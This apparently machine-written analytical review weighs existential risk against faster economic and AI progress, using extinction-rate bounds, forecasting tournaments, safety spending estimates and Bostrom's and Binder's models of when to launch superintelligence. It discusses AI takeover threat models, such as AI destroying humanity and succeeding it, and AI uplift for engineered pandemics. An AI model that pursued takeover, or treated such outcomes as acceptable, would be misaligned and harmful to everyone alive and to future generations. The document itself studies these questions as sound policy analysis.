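The reply is much weaker if a single technology could settle humanity's future sooner. Alex HT acknowledged that if AI does so within the next 50 to 100 years, the long-term benefits of a growth boom may never arrive. A policy failure would then need to last only until AI had settled humanity's future.

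## What estimates say about present danger and safety effort

The case for speed depends on how large the danger is, how much of it comes from introducing new technology, and how readily people pay to reduce it. Researchers have measured very little of this. They can date fossils and add up budgets, but they must rely on judgment to estimate how likely a human-made catastrophe is to end civilization.

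### What a record of survival can show

The best-supported estimate is for the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and disease. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) asked how high the yearly risk could be before humanity's long survival became implausibly lucky. They chose this method over adding up the risk from each cause because any list of causes might miss some.

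The genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old. With a constant extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, it would have had only a 10% chance of lasting that long, so the true rate is probably lower. A more cautious calculation uses only the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* and rules out only rates that would have given the species a one-in-a-million chance or less of surviving that long. It gives an upper limit of 1 in 14,000 a year, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues regard as almost certain, making it more secure than the better-known figure of 1 in 870,000.

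Survivorship bias could distort these limits, since a species that died out early would never have been able to estimate them. In the simplest model of this bias, the limits rise by less than a factor of two. The distortion would be severe only if scientific observers could almost never appear early in a species' history, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find implausible. The limits are also consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals. But they apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so they may not cover natural diseases, which can now spread by airplane.

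The same method puts only a weak limit on human-made risk. If the hazard were 2.8% a year, civilization would have had a 10% chance of surviving the 81 or so years since the first nuclear weapons. By the standard that gives 1 in 870,000 for natural risk, the record since 1945 therefore rules out only hazards above 2.8% a year. Every estimate of human-made existential risk discussed below is lower than that.

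### Judgments of human-made risk

The economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction to set the weight it gave future generations. That chance is about 870 times the lower of the two upper limits on natural extinction risk and 14 times the higher, more cautious one.

Other figures come from multiplying guesses. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one in two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. If so, the risk of extinction in 1962 was at least 0.03%.

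Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* gives separate estimates for each source of danger over the next hundred years. The table's last column is not from Ord and roughly sorts these sources into state and transition risk.

| Source | Ord's estimate for the century | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | State |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Mostly state |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Mostly state |
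| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Both |
| AI with goals that conflict with people's | 1 in 10 | Mostly transition, if the outcome is settled soon after launch |
| Other and unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 50 and 1 in 30 | Unknown |

The case for speed depends heavily on this sorting, even when the total danger is the same. The figures here treat this century as the whole dangerous period and leave out the last row. If engineered pandemics are a state risk and AI is a transition risk, state risk comes to 3.6 percentage points and transition risk to 10. A small acceleration then lowers the total only if the pace exponent ζ is below about 1.36. If engineered pandemics come from new experiments and so are also a transition risk, the limit on ζ falls to about 1.02. If they are a state risk and half of the AI risk comes from operating systems that already exist, as in Gan's scenario, the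 limit rises to about 2.7.

Informed people's estimates of extinction risk differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters," people with strong records of predicting short-term events. Participants debated the risks for months and could revise their forecasts. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, compares participants by how well they predicted one another's answers. The superforecasters who were best at this put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the experts who were worst at it put the chance at 32%. Spread evenly over the period, the annual risks are about 0.005% and 0.5%, a hundredfold difference.

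*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. These estimates don't separate the danger of introducing advanced AI from the danger of living with it, so they can't show whether moving faster would lower the risk.

### A year of science or a year's pause

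Clancy's study, first drafted in 2023, is the most detailed attempt to use such forecasts to decide whether science should go faster. It covers only engineered pandemics, because universities still do most basic biology, while AI progress depends mainly on companies. It therefore leaves out AI and nuclear weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, both groups in the tournament thought each of these more likely than biology to cause a catastrophe or extinction.

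Clancy compares a world where science continues as usual with one where it stops for a year. A year of science eventually raises everyone's income by about 0.25% and provides a little over half of a normal year's gain in life expectancy. But these benefits take about 74 years to reach the average person, because a discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology and the technology takes about another 54 to spread around the world.

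The danger arrives much sooner in Clancy's baseline, where science enables small groups to engineer far deadlier viruses after about 15 years. Everyone's yearly risk of death then rises by a fixed amount. Pausing science for a year delays this increase by a year. Clancy also discounts the future by 2% a year because AI or some other upheaval might make past trends useless as a guide.

If extinction is impossible, science is worth its risks as long as the extra mortality is below about 0.13% to 0.15% a year, depending on how the model treats health. For comparison, COVID-19 killed about 0.1% of the world's people in 2021. The superforecasters' answers imply extra mortality of 0.0021% a year and the biosecurity experts' imply 0.0385%, both well below the limit.

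Participants gave the chance of a pandemic above a certain size by a certain date. To get these inputs from their answers, Clancy had to assume how many people each pandemic would kill and when the danger would begin. Only 14 biosecurity experts took part.

Once extinction is considered, the answer depends on whose forecasts are right. Clancy calculates how valuable the long-run future must be before pausing is better, measuring that value in years of the whole world's present well-being.

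| Forecasts used | Yearly extinction risk | Pausing is better if the future is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.00016% | 19,000 to 91,000 years |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.02286% | 95 to 472 years |

Someone who values the future at a thousand years of present well-being should therefore favor pausing science if the experts are right and continuing it if the superforecasters are right.

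The danger in this model is a state risk, but faster science can still increase it because the dangerous period starts sooner without ending sooner. The period ends only when something else, such as transformative AI, changes the world, so advancing science by a year adds a year of exposure. In the simplest argument for acceleration, by contrast, faster progress also ends the period sooner.

Clancy considers that possibility too. The experts' forecasts imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity will fall from 0.41% in 2030–2050 to 0.13% later in the century, even without transformative AI. If science causes that fall, faster science could reduce the time spent in danger. But the forecasts are too uncertain to be strong evidence of a fall, and they don't include an explanation for it.

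Clancy thinks the superforecasters are probably right, and gives the experts a 25% chance of being right. If the experts are right, he thinks there is a 50% chance that new discoveries are still needed to create the danger, and a 50% chance that faster science could shorten the dangerous period. This leaves about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

Even if there were only a 6% chance that the experts' figures applied, and no chance of extinction otherwise, pausing science would be worth losing its ordinary benefits for anyone who valued the future at more than about 1,500 to 7,600 years. But Clancy's odds also imply at least a 6% chance that the experts are right about the danger and that faster science would shorten it. He declines to combine these possibilities into one answer because he distrusts models applied so far beyond experience.

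### Newer evidence on the forecasts

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions was unrelated to their views on long-term risk.

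This weakens one of Clancy's reasons for trusting the superforecasters, the limited evidence that they had better track records. Two other reasons still hold. People who understood other participants' views best tended to give lower risk estimates, and people who worried most about AI also gave higher chances of natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, which suggests that they are pessimistic in general.

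Newer surveys put more weight on AI's ability to help people misuse biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) asked 46 experts to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

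*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result with a model based partly on past attacks. If AI helped many more science graduates make pathogens and plan attacks, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that most forecasters have since lowered their estimates a little, after seeing the results of a trial in which people used AI for laboratory work.

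Clancy's result for ordinary deaths still holds, because twelve thousand deaths a year is about 0.00015% of the world's population, nearly a thousand times below the break-even level. These newer estimates are about epidemics, not extinction, so they can't replace the 2022 forecasts for the harder question of extinction risk. But they make it more plausible that AI could create the danger using biology that is already published. If so, pausing science would delay the benefits without delaying the danger.

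### How much people spend on safety

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated that around 2020 the world spent about $100 million a year on work aimed specifically at reducing existential risk. Much other spending also helps, including spending on disease surveillance, arms control and laboratory safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's definition of safety spending is broader still and includes the cost of regulation.

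By that broader measure, rich countries have spent more and more on safety for decades. Clancy cites evidence that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970, and that a growing share of research has gone to health. This fits the idea behind the Kuznets curve, but most of the effort goes toward harms that people can already see.

People can also respond very quickly to a visible danger. About 5% of new scientific papers published after May 2020 concerned COVID-19, and there were many clinical trials, even for a disease that could kill so many people. Jones estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. An engineered pandemic that humanity survived might provoke a similar response.

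Spending on AI safety is hard to add up because companies often do safety research as part of making better products, but it is still much smaller than investment in AI. Companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI. Even if AI safety alone received $1 billion, ten times Ord's total for all existential risks, that would be less than 1% of the investment.

### How much a planner would spend

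US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones concludes that if the risk comes within the next twenty years, spending about 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. Like Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument, the calculation counts only people alive today.

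Jones then allows for safety spending that works imperfectly. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction within ten years, about the same as Stern's 0.1% a year. Safety work can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. In the March 2025 draft, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best spending level averages 8.1% of GDP, although in a third of them the best policy is to spend nothing.

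These percentages appear to be much too high for the draft's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about $33,000. Even the first 1% of a year's GDP, or $850 per person, would buy only about $350 worth of safety. The model seems to measure spending over ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes the benefit ten times too large. With matching units, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero.

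The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model also spends nothing on safety at first. But neither model measures how much the first sacrifices for safety reduce risk. Both assume that risk changes smoothly with spending, while real safeguards vary enormously in price and effectiveness.

Some inexpensive safeguards may greatly reduce risk. The experts in the 2025 biosecurity survey considered a world where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They put the annual risk of a large epidemic at 1.25%, but at 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These figures are judgments rather than measured effects, but they imply that two fairly narrow measures could remove about two-thirds of the risk.

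A safeguard against extinction can be worth buying even if it works much less well than that. At $10 million a life, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so a $10 billion program would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.0003 percentage points, or about one in 340,000. That is a hundred times Ord's estimate of spending by the whole world in 2020, but only about 0.03% of US GDP. If safeguards that effective are available, governments are spending far too little on them, though Jones's calculation doesn't establish that they should spend 8% or 16% of GDP.

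## Arguments for making growth as fast as possible

Some people want faster growth for benefits such as higher incomes and longer lives. Others want it because they think it makes humanity more likely to survive. Evidence for one argument may not support the other. For example, two centuries of rising living standards show that growth has been good for people, but not that it has made extinction less likely.

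### Compounding growth

The economist Tyler Cowen mainly argues from the benefits. The case in his 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments* goes roughly like this:

1. Richer societies are better places to live in almost every way, provided that "wealth" includes things like leisure and a clean environment.
2. Growth compounds, so a small difference in the growth rate eventually makes an enormous difference to living standards.
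3. People in the distant future matter about as much as people today.
4. Raising the growth rate for a very long time therefore does more good than almost any one-time benefit.

Over two centuries, incomes rise about sevenfold at 1% annual growth and more than fiftyfold at 2%. But Cowen supports faster growth only if governments don't violate basic human rights to achieve it and the growth is sustainable, which rules out a boom that ends in collapse.

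The sustainability condition matters a lot. Suppose a policy raises growth from 2% to 3% a year but also adds 0.5 percentage points to the annual risk of extinction. Expected wealth, which is wealth multiplied by the chance that anyone is alive to enjoy it, then grows by about 2.5% a year. Someone who maximized only expected wealth would accept the policy, even though it would leave humanity with less than a 1% chance of lasting another thousand years. Cowen's rule forbids the policy, which makes existential risk a limit on growth.

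Existential risk can also be a reason for growth. In his Marginal Revolution post *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), Cowen recommended an essay by Aschenbrenner arguing that faster growth lowers the total risk. Faster growth can lower or raise that risk, depending on whether growth is below or above the safest rate that Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe.

In *Is sustainable growth optimal?*, Baranzini and Bourguignon (1995) found conditions under which the growth path that maximizes expected well-being also minimizes the chance of extinction. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model, the path that is best for well-being is never exactly the safest one, because giving up more consumption always increases safety, so the safest policy would leave people with nothing to consume.

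Even a planner who could choose only the growth rate would usually choose a rate slightly above the safest one, because a small increase from there adds almost no risk but still raises incomes. The best and safest rates would be the same if, for instance, society couldn't grow any faster than the safest rate.

### The essay against "safe stagnation"

Aschenbrenner's essay, which Cowen recommended, appeared in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2020. In it, he values growth mainly for its effect on safety and argues against choosing "safe stagnation" for the sake of future generations. He claims that stagnation would leave the world in danger and that greater wealth would lead people to make it safer.

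The claim about stagnation follows from the simplest model of state risk, but the claim about wealth needs evidence. Aschenbrenner takes much of that evidence from disease. Innovation and growing wealth helped to eradicate smallpox, for example. He also compares COVID-19 with the 1918 flu, in a passage that *Book Review* quotes. American restrictions in 1918 lasted only about a month on average, although the flu was arguably deadlier and killed younger people. Aschenbrenner thinks people gave up much more in 2020 because they were richer and so valued their lives more.

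That is probably part of the explanation. But people in 2020 also understood viruses much better and could often work from home, which made restrictions more useful and less disruptive. Wealth also doesn't explain the differences between rich countries. A commenter on the review pointed out that Australia and New Zealand had eliminated the virus within their borders by June 2020, before vaccines existed, and concluded that the obstacle elsewhere was coordination. People made these sacrifices after the disease had arrived, which would be too late for a danger that kills everyone.

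The essay also presents a choice between stagnation and growth, but a society could keep growing and spend a larger share of its resources on safety. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* thought most people who worry about existential risk were already working toward this and were not trying to slow growth. Aschenbrenner's argument also relies on safety spending, so it gives them no reason to stop this work.

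### If growth is coming anyway

Trammell's argument, which came up earlier in connection with the safest growth rate, doesn't require anyone to know whether growth is dangerous. It has four steps:

1. Growth is more or less inevitable.
2. Growth either always raises existential risk or always lowers it, but nobody knows which.
3. If it always raises the risk, catastrophe will happen eventually, whatever people do about the pace.
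4. People should therefore act as if growth lowers the risk, and speed it up.

Suppose the annual risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1% today. If growth lowers that risk by 1% of its value every year, humanity has a 90.5% chance of surviving forever, and doubling the pace to 2% raises the chance to 95.1%. If growth instead raises the risk by 1% a year, catastrophe is eventually certain, and humanity has an even chance of lasting another 207 years. Doubling the pace reduces that to 135 years. For someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely, doubling the pace therefore raises the chance of permanent survival by 2.3 percentage points, though catastrophe would probably come sooner if growth raises the risk.

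But growth could raise the risk only temporarily. Suppose the bad case is a limited series of dangerous new technologies, with a cumulative risk of 0.5 at the present pace and no danger afterward. If the pace exponent ζ is 2, doubling the pace doubles that risk and lowers the chance of survival from 61% to 37%. If this case and the good one are equally likely, doubling the pace lowers the overall chance of survival from 76% to 66%. Because survival is possible in the bad case here, people have to consider that case when they decide how fast to grow.

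The first step is also weaker than it sounds. Even if growth is bound to continue, the argument is useful only if people can change its speed, and people who can speed it up can probably slow it down too.

### Speed without regulation

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that technology is the only source of growth that can last forever, and that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology creates. In his view, slowing AI would therefore lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. He counts "existential risk" and "sustainability" among the slogans of a long campaign against technology.

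People have often solved the problems that new technology created, but those successes are weak evidence that humanity can handle the risk of extinction, because extinction would leave nobody to invent a solution. Andreessen also doesn't try to estimate how large the danger is.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result depends largely on growth bringing strict regulation sooner, so it gives Andreessen's manifesto less support than it may seem to. Citing Andreessen, they say that some critics of AI regulation seem to think the share of possible consumption that people keep should never fall far below 100%. Nothing in their paper supports that view.

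Without regulation (x fixed at 100%), the hazard in the simulation would rise forever and catastrophe would be certain. Faster growth would only bring it sooner. Humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 130 more years at 2% growth, but only about 80 at 4%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest being selective about safety measures and supporting those that are well targeted and do little harm to technological progress in general. That would be a reason to oppose a clumsy rule that slowed all research, but not a rule that restricted a particularly dangerous experiment.

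*AI acceleration*, a newsletter essay from January 2025, uses their model to present faster AI as the solution to AI risk. The model alone doesn't justify this, because speeding up only AI would not be a sector-neutral acceleration.

### Delay against the odds of survival

A small loss of safety may outweigh even enormous benefits from growth. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with a seemingly overwhelming argument for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every century of delay in settling them would lose about 10^23 potential lives, or more than 10 trillion for each second of delay.

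But galaxies last for billions of years. If their resources remain usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes only 1% of them. Lowering the chance of ever reaching them by one percentage point loses the same expected amount. Bostrom therefore concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. His argument assumes that creating more happy lives is good, that their value adds up, and that lives in the distant future count about as much as lives today.

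On these assumptions, the effect of growth on survival matters far more than its other benefits. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a ten-year leap raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points. By Bostrom's estimate, that much added safety would justify a delay of about seven million years, so gaining ten years matters little by comparison. His argument therefore favors faster growth when it makes survival more likely, and opposes giving up safety for speed.

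Diminishing returns to consumption lead to a similar conclusion, even without considering other galaxies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if the utility curvature γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so the benefits of faster growth come mostly in the near future, while the losses from an existential catastrophe last forever.

In their simulation, γ is 1.5 and a year of life at today's consumption has a utility of about 1.33. If technology leaps ahead by ten years and people consume everything they can, the leap adds 0.063 to utility in the first year, 0.023 a year after a century, and 0.003 a year after three centuries. The gains over all future time total about 6.3, a little less than five years of present well-being. By comparison, if humanity could last 10,000 years, raising its chance of doing so by one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred years of present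 well-being.

If γ is 1 or less, faster growth can keep producing large gains far into the future, and these may be comparable to the losses from extinction, which makes Cowen's argument from compounding much stronger. The argument would also be stronger if growth led to much larger populations or longer lives, because those benefits don't necessarily fade as people get richer.

### Whether progress also brings the end closer

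The calculation above assumes that a leap forward doesn't change when humanity's future ends. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord (2024) argues that the benefits of progress depend heavily on this assumption. He imagines everything, including science, the economy and moral norms, moving ahead by one year.

If faster growth brings every later stage of development forward by a year and the date of humanity's end is fixed, people lose one year at today's quality of life and gain one at the quality of life just before the end, which could be a large improvement. But if the end also comes a year earlier, people lose a year without gaining another.

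Ord's chapter on humanity's long-term future gives formulas for small changes. Let v₀ be the value of a year for humanity now, v_end the value of a year just before the end, and d the number of years by which progress moves ahead. The future's total value then changes by about

(v_end − v₀) × d if the end date is fixed, and

−v₀ × d if the end moves forward too.

The chapter has similar conditions for a permanent speed-up.

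| Change | If the end date is fixed | If the end comes sooner too |
|---|---|---|
| All progress moves ahead by a year | Good if life just before the end is better than life now | Bad if life now is worth having |
| All progress permanently speeds up | Good if life just before the end is better than the average over the whole future | Bad if the future as a whole is worth having |

The date of humanity's end would be fixed if the cause were the sun burning out or a large asteroid hitting the Earth, assuming people couldn't prevent it. Faster progress would probably bring the end sooner if humanity used up its resources, or if it invented a weapon that inevitably destroyed it soon afterward. Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely or conclude that progress is bad, and he leaves open the argument that progress is better than none.

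Advancing progress can be worthwhile even if people aren't sure that the end date is fixed. Ord notes that if the final years will be ten times as good as the present, a 10% chance of a fixed date is enough on average. In general, the chance must be higher than v₀/v_end, the value of a year now divided by the value of a year at the end. With the simulation's utility function, a person's life can never become more than about 1.5 times as good as it is now, so the required chance would be about two-thirds. It would be lower if the population grew and the extra people's lives counted toward the value of each year.

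The Progress Forum question *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* received one answer, which pointed to Aschenbrenner's essay. How well the essay answers Ord depends on the kind of risk. Ord treats the case where faster progress brings humanity's end forward as roughly one of transition risk, where people face the same dangerous steps a year earlier. With state risk, which builds up over time spent in a dangerous state, moving ahead by a year also avoids a year of danger.

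Suppose the danger is 0.1% a year. If humanity skips a year, it loses one year at today's quality of life but avoids a 0.1% chance of losing everything afterward. Skipping the year is worthwhile if the rest of the future is worth more than a thousand years at today's quality. Aschenbrenner's argument can therefore withstand Ord's objection if most of the danger is state risk and a long future is possible, but not if most of the danger comes from steps people will have to take anyway.

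Ord also considers the common view that steady growth of 3% to 5% a year keeps the world stable. That could be a good reason to raise growth from 2%, but not to raise it beyond 5%. If progress does bring humanity's end closer, its advocates would have to admit that growth may shorten humanity's future and argue that collapse would be worse.

### Faster AI for people alive today

The arguments so far give a lot of weight to future generations. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, gives much more weight to people who are already alive. Barnett is a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI. His argument has four main premises:

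1. Nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years, so its effects in the near future should usually decide the matter.
2. If AI destroyed humanity, AI systems would probably build a civilization of their own. This would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but it would not be the permanent loss of intelligent life that Bostrom had in mind.
3. AI capable of killing everyone would also be capable of curing diseases and aging, so delaying it would cost many lives.
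4. Delay would do little to make AI safer, because people mostly learn to make technologies safe by using them, as they did with airplanes and anesthesia.

Bostrom had partly anticipated this in 2003. Someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway, he wrote, has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that today's people will die of old age before advanced technology can save them. (Bostrom developed this idea into a model of when to launch advanced AI in 2026.)

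Barnett would accept some delays. He would support a one-year delay if it lowered the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. He says a ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths. That seems too high, because about 60 million people die each year, and even an AI that prevented every death would save closer to 600 million people in ten years. The lower figure wouldn't change his conclusion in either example.

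One of the strongest replies to the second premise came from a commenter called Denkenberger, who pointed out that the argument requires a future run by AI to be almost exactly as valuable as one run by people. With 10^23 possible future lives at stake, even a tiny difference in value would matter more than eight billion deaths. Barnett answered that preventing an AI takeover now might only delay the loss of human control, so the benefit would be brief. Denkenberger replied that this works only if people are certain to lose control eventually, because even a 1% chance of keeping it would leave an enormous amount of value at stake.

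Denkenberger seems right about this, if such distant effects count at all. Barnett can still appeal to the first premise and refuse to base policy on them. But then he can't rely on the claim that an AI civilization would probably flourish, because that is also a prediction about the distant future.

AI might also cause extinction without leaving a successor. Toby Tremlett gave the example of people using AI to make biological weapons before AI systems can maintain themselves. If everyone died, power plants would fail and the AI systems would stop too. Dylan Richardson questioned whether AI systems would have minds like ours, and thought they might have only brief experiences that end with each task.

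Charlie Guthmann objected to the third premise. New drugs take many years to develop and test, often for reasons that better ideas wouldn't fix, so Barnett can't treat the harms of AI as unpredictable and its medical benefits as guaranteed. This objection makes the benefits less certain, but it doesn't remove the harm of delay. If AI leads to a cure ten years after AI arrives, postponing AI by a year still postpones the cure by a year, unless something else is delaying the cure.

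Another commenter, titotal, agreed that people learn to handle technology by using it, but saw this as a reason to go slower, since rapid change is harder to adapt to. Investigators and regulators also survived each airplane crash and could learn from it. If a new AI system arrives before people have understood the problems of the last one, speeding up further could reduce what they learn from each system.

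So the history of airplanes isn't enough to support the fourth premise, and much depends on that premise. About 60 million people die each year, so a one-year delay would cause the deaths of at most about 0.75% of the people alive today. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, even if only the lives of people alive today counted, and each counted equally.

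## When to launch advanced AI

Barnett compares launching AI now with launching it after a fixed delay. But if safety research keeps making AI safer and waiting exposes people to other dangers, there may be a best date to launch. The simplest models treat the launch as a single event that either kills everyone or succeeds and ends the other dangers.

### The best date for human survival

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) describes a minimal model of this kind that Binder published in 2021. The launch is a transition risk, and the dangers people face while they wait are a state risk. Let h be the background hazard, meaning the chance per year of extinction from everything except the AI. Let p(T) be the chance that an AI launched T years from now causes extinction. Humanity's chance of survival is then

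S(T) = e^(−hT) × (1 − p(T))

The first factor is the chance of lasting until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Each extra year of waiting lowers the first by a proportion h and raises the second by a proportion −p′/(1 − p), where p′ is the yearly change in p and is negative while safety improves. Waiting therefore pays as long as

−p′/(1 − p) > h

Suppose a launch today would carry a 10% risk, and the risk falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year. At first, waiting raises the chance of a safe launch at a relative rate of about 1.1% a year. If the background hazard h is higher than that, people should launch immediately. Otherwise they should wait until the launch risk has fallen to h/(h + 0.1).

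| Background hazard per year | Best wait | Launch risk by then | Survival if people launch now | Survival with the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 46 years | 0.1% | 90% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 23 years | 1.0% | 90% | 96.7% |
| 1% | 1 year | 9.1% | 90% | 90.0% |
| 2% | None | 10% | 90% | 90% |

Ord's estimates for nuclear war, environmental damage and engineered pandemics come to about 0.04% a year, which would make the optimal wait a little over thirty years. Misjudging the background hazard in either direction can lower the chance of survival. If people waited 23 years when the hazard was actually 1% a year, their chance of survival would be 79% instead of 90%. If they launched after one year when it was actually 0.1%, the chance would be 91% instead of 97%.

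A higher starting risk lengthens the best wait but doesn't change the launch risk people should accept. With a background hazard of 0.1% and a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 39 years, and the launch risk by then is still 1%.

Both faster and slower safety progress can shorten the best wait. If the starting risk is 10% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 23 years. If the risk falls by 50% a year, the best wait is about 8 years, because little risk soon remains. If it falls by only 1% a year, the best wait is about 10 years, because further waiting reduces the risk so little.

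Binder's rule assumes that a successful launch eliminates the background hazard. If AI removed only half of it, launching sooner would avoid only half as much danger, and the best wait at 0.1% would be about 30 years. The rule also assumes that AI gets safer with time, and it leaves out competing developers, who might launch first.

Never launching is the worst choice in this model, because a constant background hazard makes extinction eventually certain. If nobody could ever make AI safer, even an AI with a 90% chance of killing everyone would be better than no AI. That conclusion depends on the world staying dangerous without AI. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main simulation, growing wealth gives humanity a 65% chance of surviving forever. An AI whose launch risk stayed at 40% would lower that chance to 60% at best, so never launching it would be better.

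### The best date for people alive today

Bostrom's own model instead aims to maximize the life expectancy of people alive now. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to heart surgery that may kill a patient who will certainly die without it. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette because people who decline to play are safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

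The basic calculation uses two life expectancies. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth and the median age. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now raises life expectancy when

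(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. Most of that tolerance comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33%.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting for AI to become safer. His formula is much like Binder's, but it replaces the background hazard with a person's yearly chance of dying from any cause. That chance is 2.5%, 25 times the 0.1% hazard used above, so waiting is much riskier. The table compares the two aims for an AI whose launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% each year, with a background hazard of 0.1%.

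| | Best for people alive today | Best for human survival |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before launch | 8 months | 29 years |
| Risk at launch | 19% | 0.9% |
| Humanity's chance of survival | 81% | 96% |
| Life expectancy of people alive today | 1,120 years | About 690 years |

The longer wait gives humanity much better odds of survival, but about half of the people alive today would die before the launch. Both dates are mathematically correct, and they differ because Bostrom's calculation counts extinction as the deaths of everyone now alive and gives no weight to the loss of future generations.

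Bostrom calculates the best delay for a wide range of cases. The columns below show the risk of launching today.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | Never launch |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
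| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

These delays are based on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year now. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the best delay for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best delay drops to 6.7 years. If people also value each additional year of a very long life a little less, it rises to 8.4 years. Launching after 8.4 years would still carry a 21% risk of killing everyone.

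### Reaching capability quickly and then pausing

So far, Bostrom has assumed that the AI could be launched at any time. He next separates the years before developers can build it from a deliberate pause before they deploy it. He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can first test the actual system. In his scenarios, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and then 2%.

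The first 1.3 years of a pause would therefore nearly halve the risk. At the slower of the two middle rates, the next five years would remove only about a quarter of the remaining risk. This is why the best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years, and why Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then being ready to pause before full deployment.

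Pausing late also makes sense for human survival if Bostrom is right about when safety work is most productive, but hurrying beforehand is much harder to defend on those grounds. In one of his scenarios, AI is ten years away, a launch today would carry a 50% risk, and safety work lowers that risk by 5% a year until the AI is ready. If nobody can speed up development, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years and launch at about 16% risk. If people could build the AI immediately, the best plan for those now alive would be to do so, pause for the same 1.3 years, and launch at about 26% risk.

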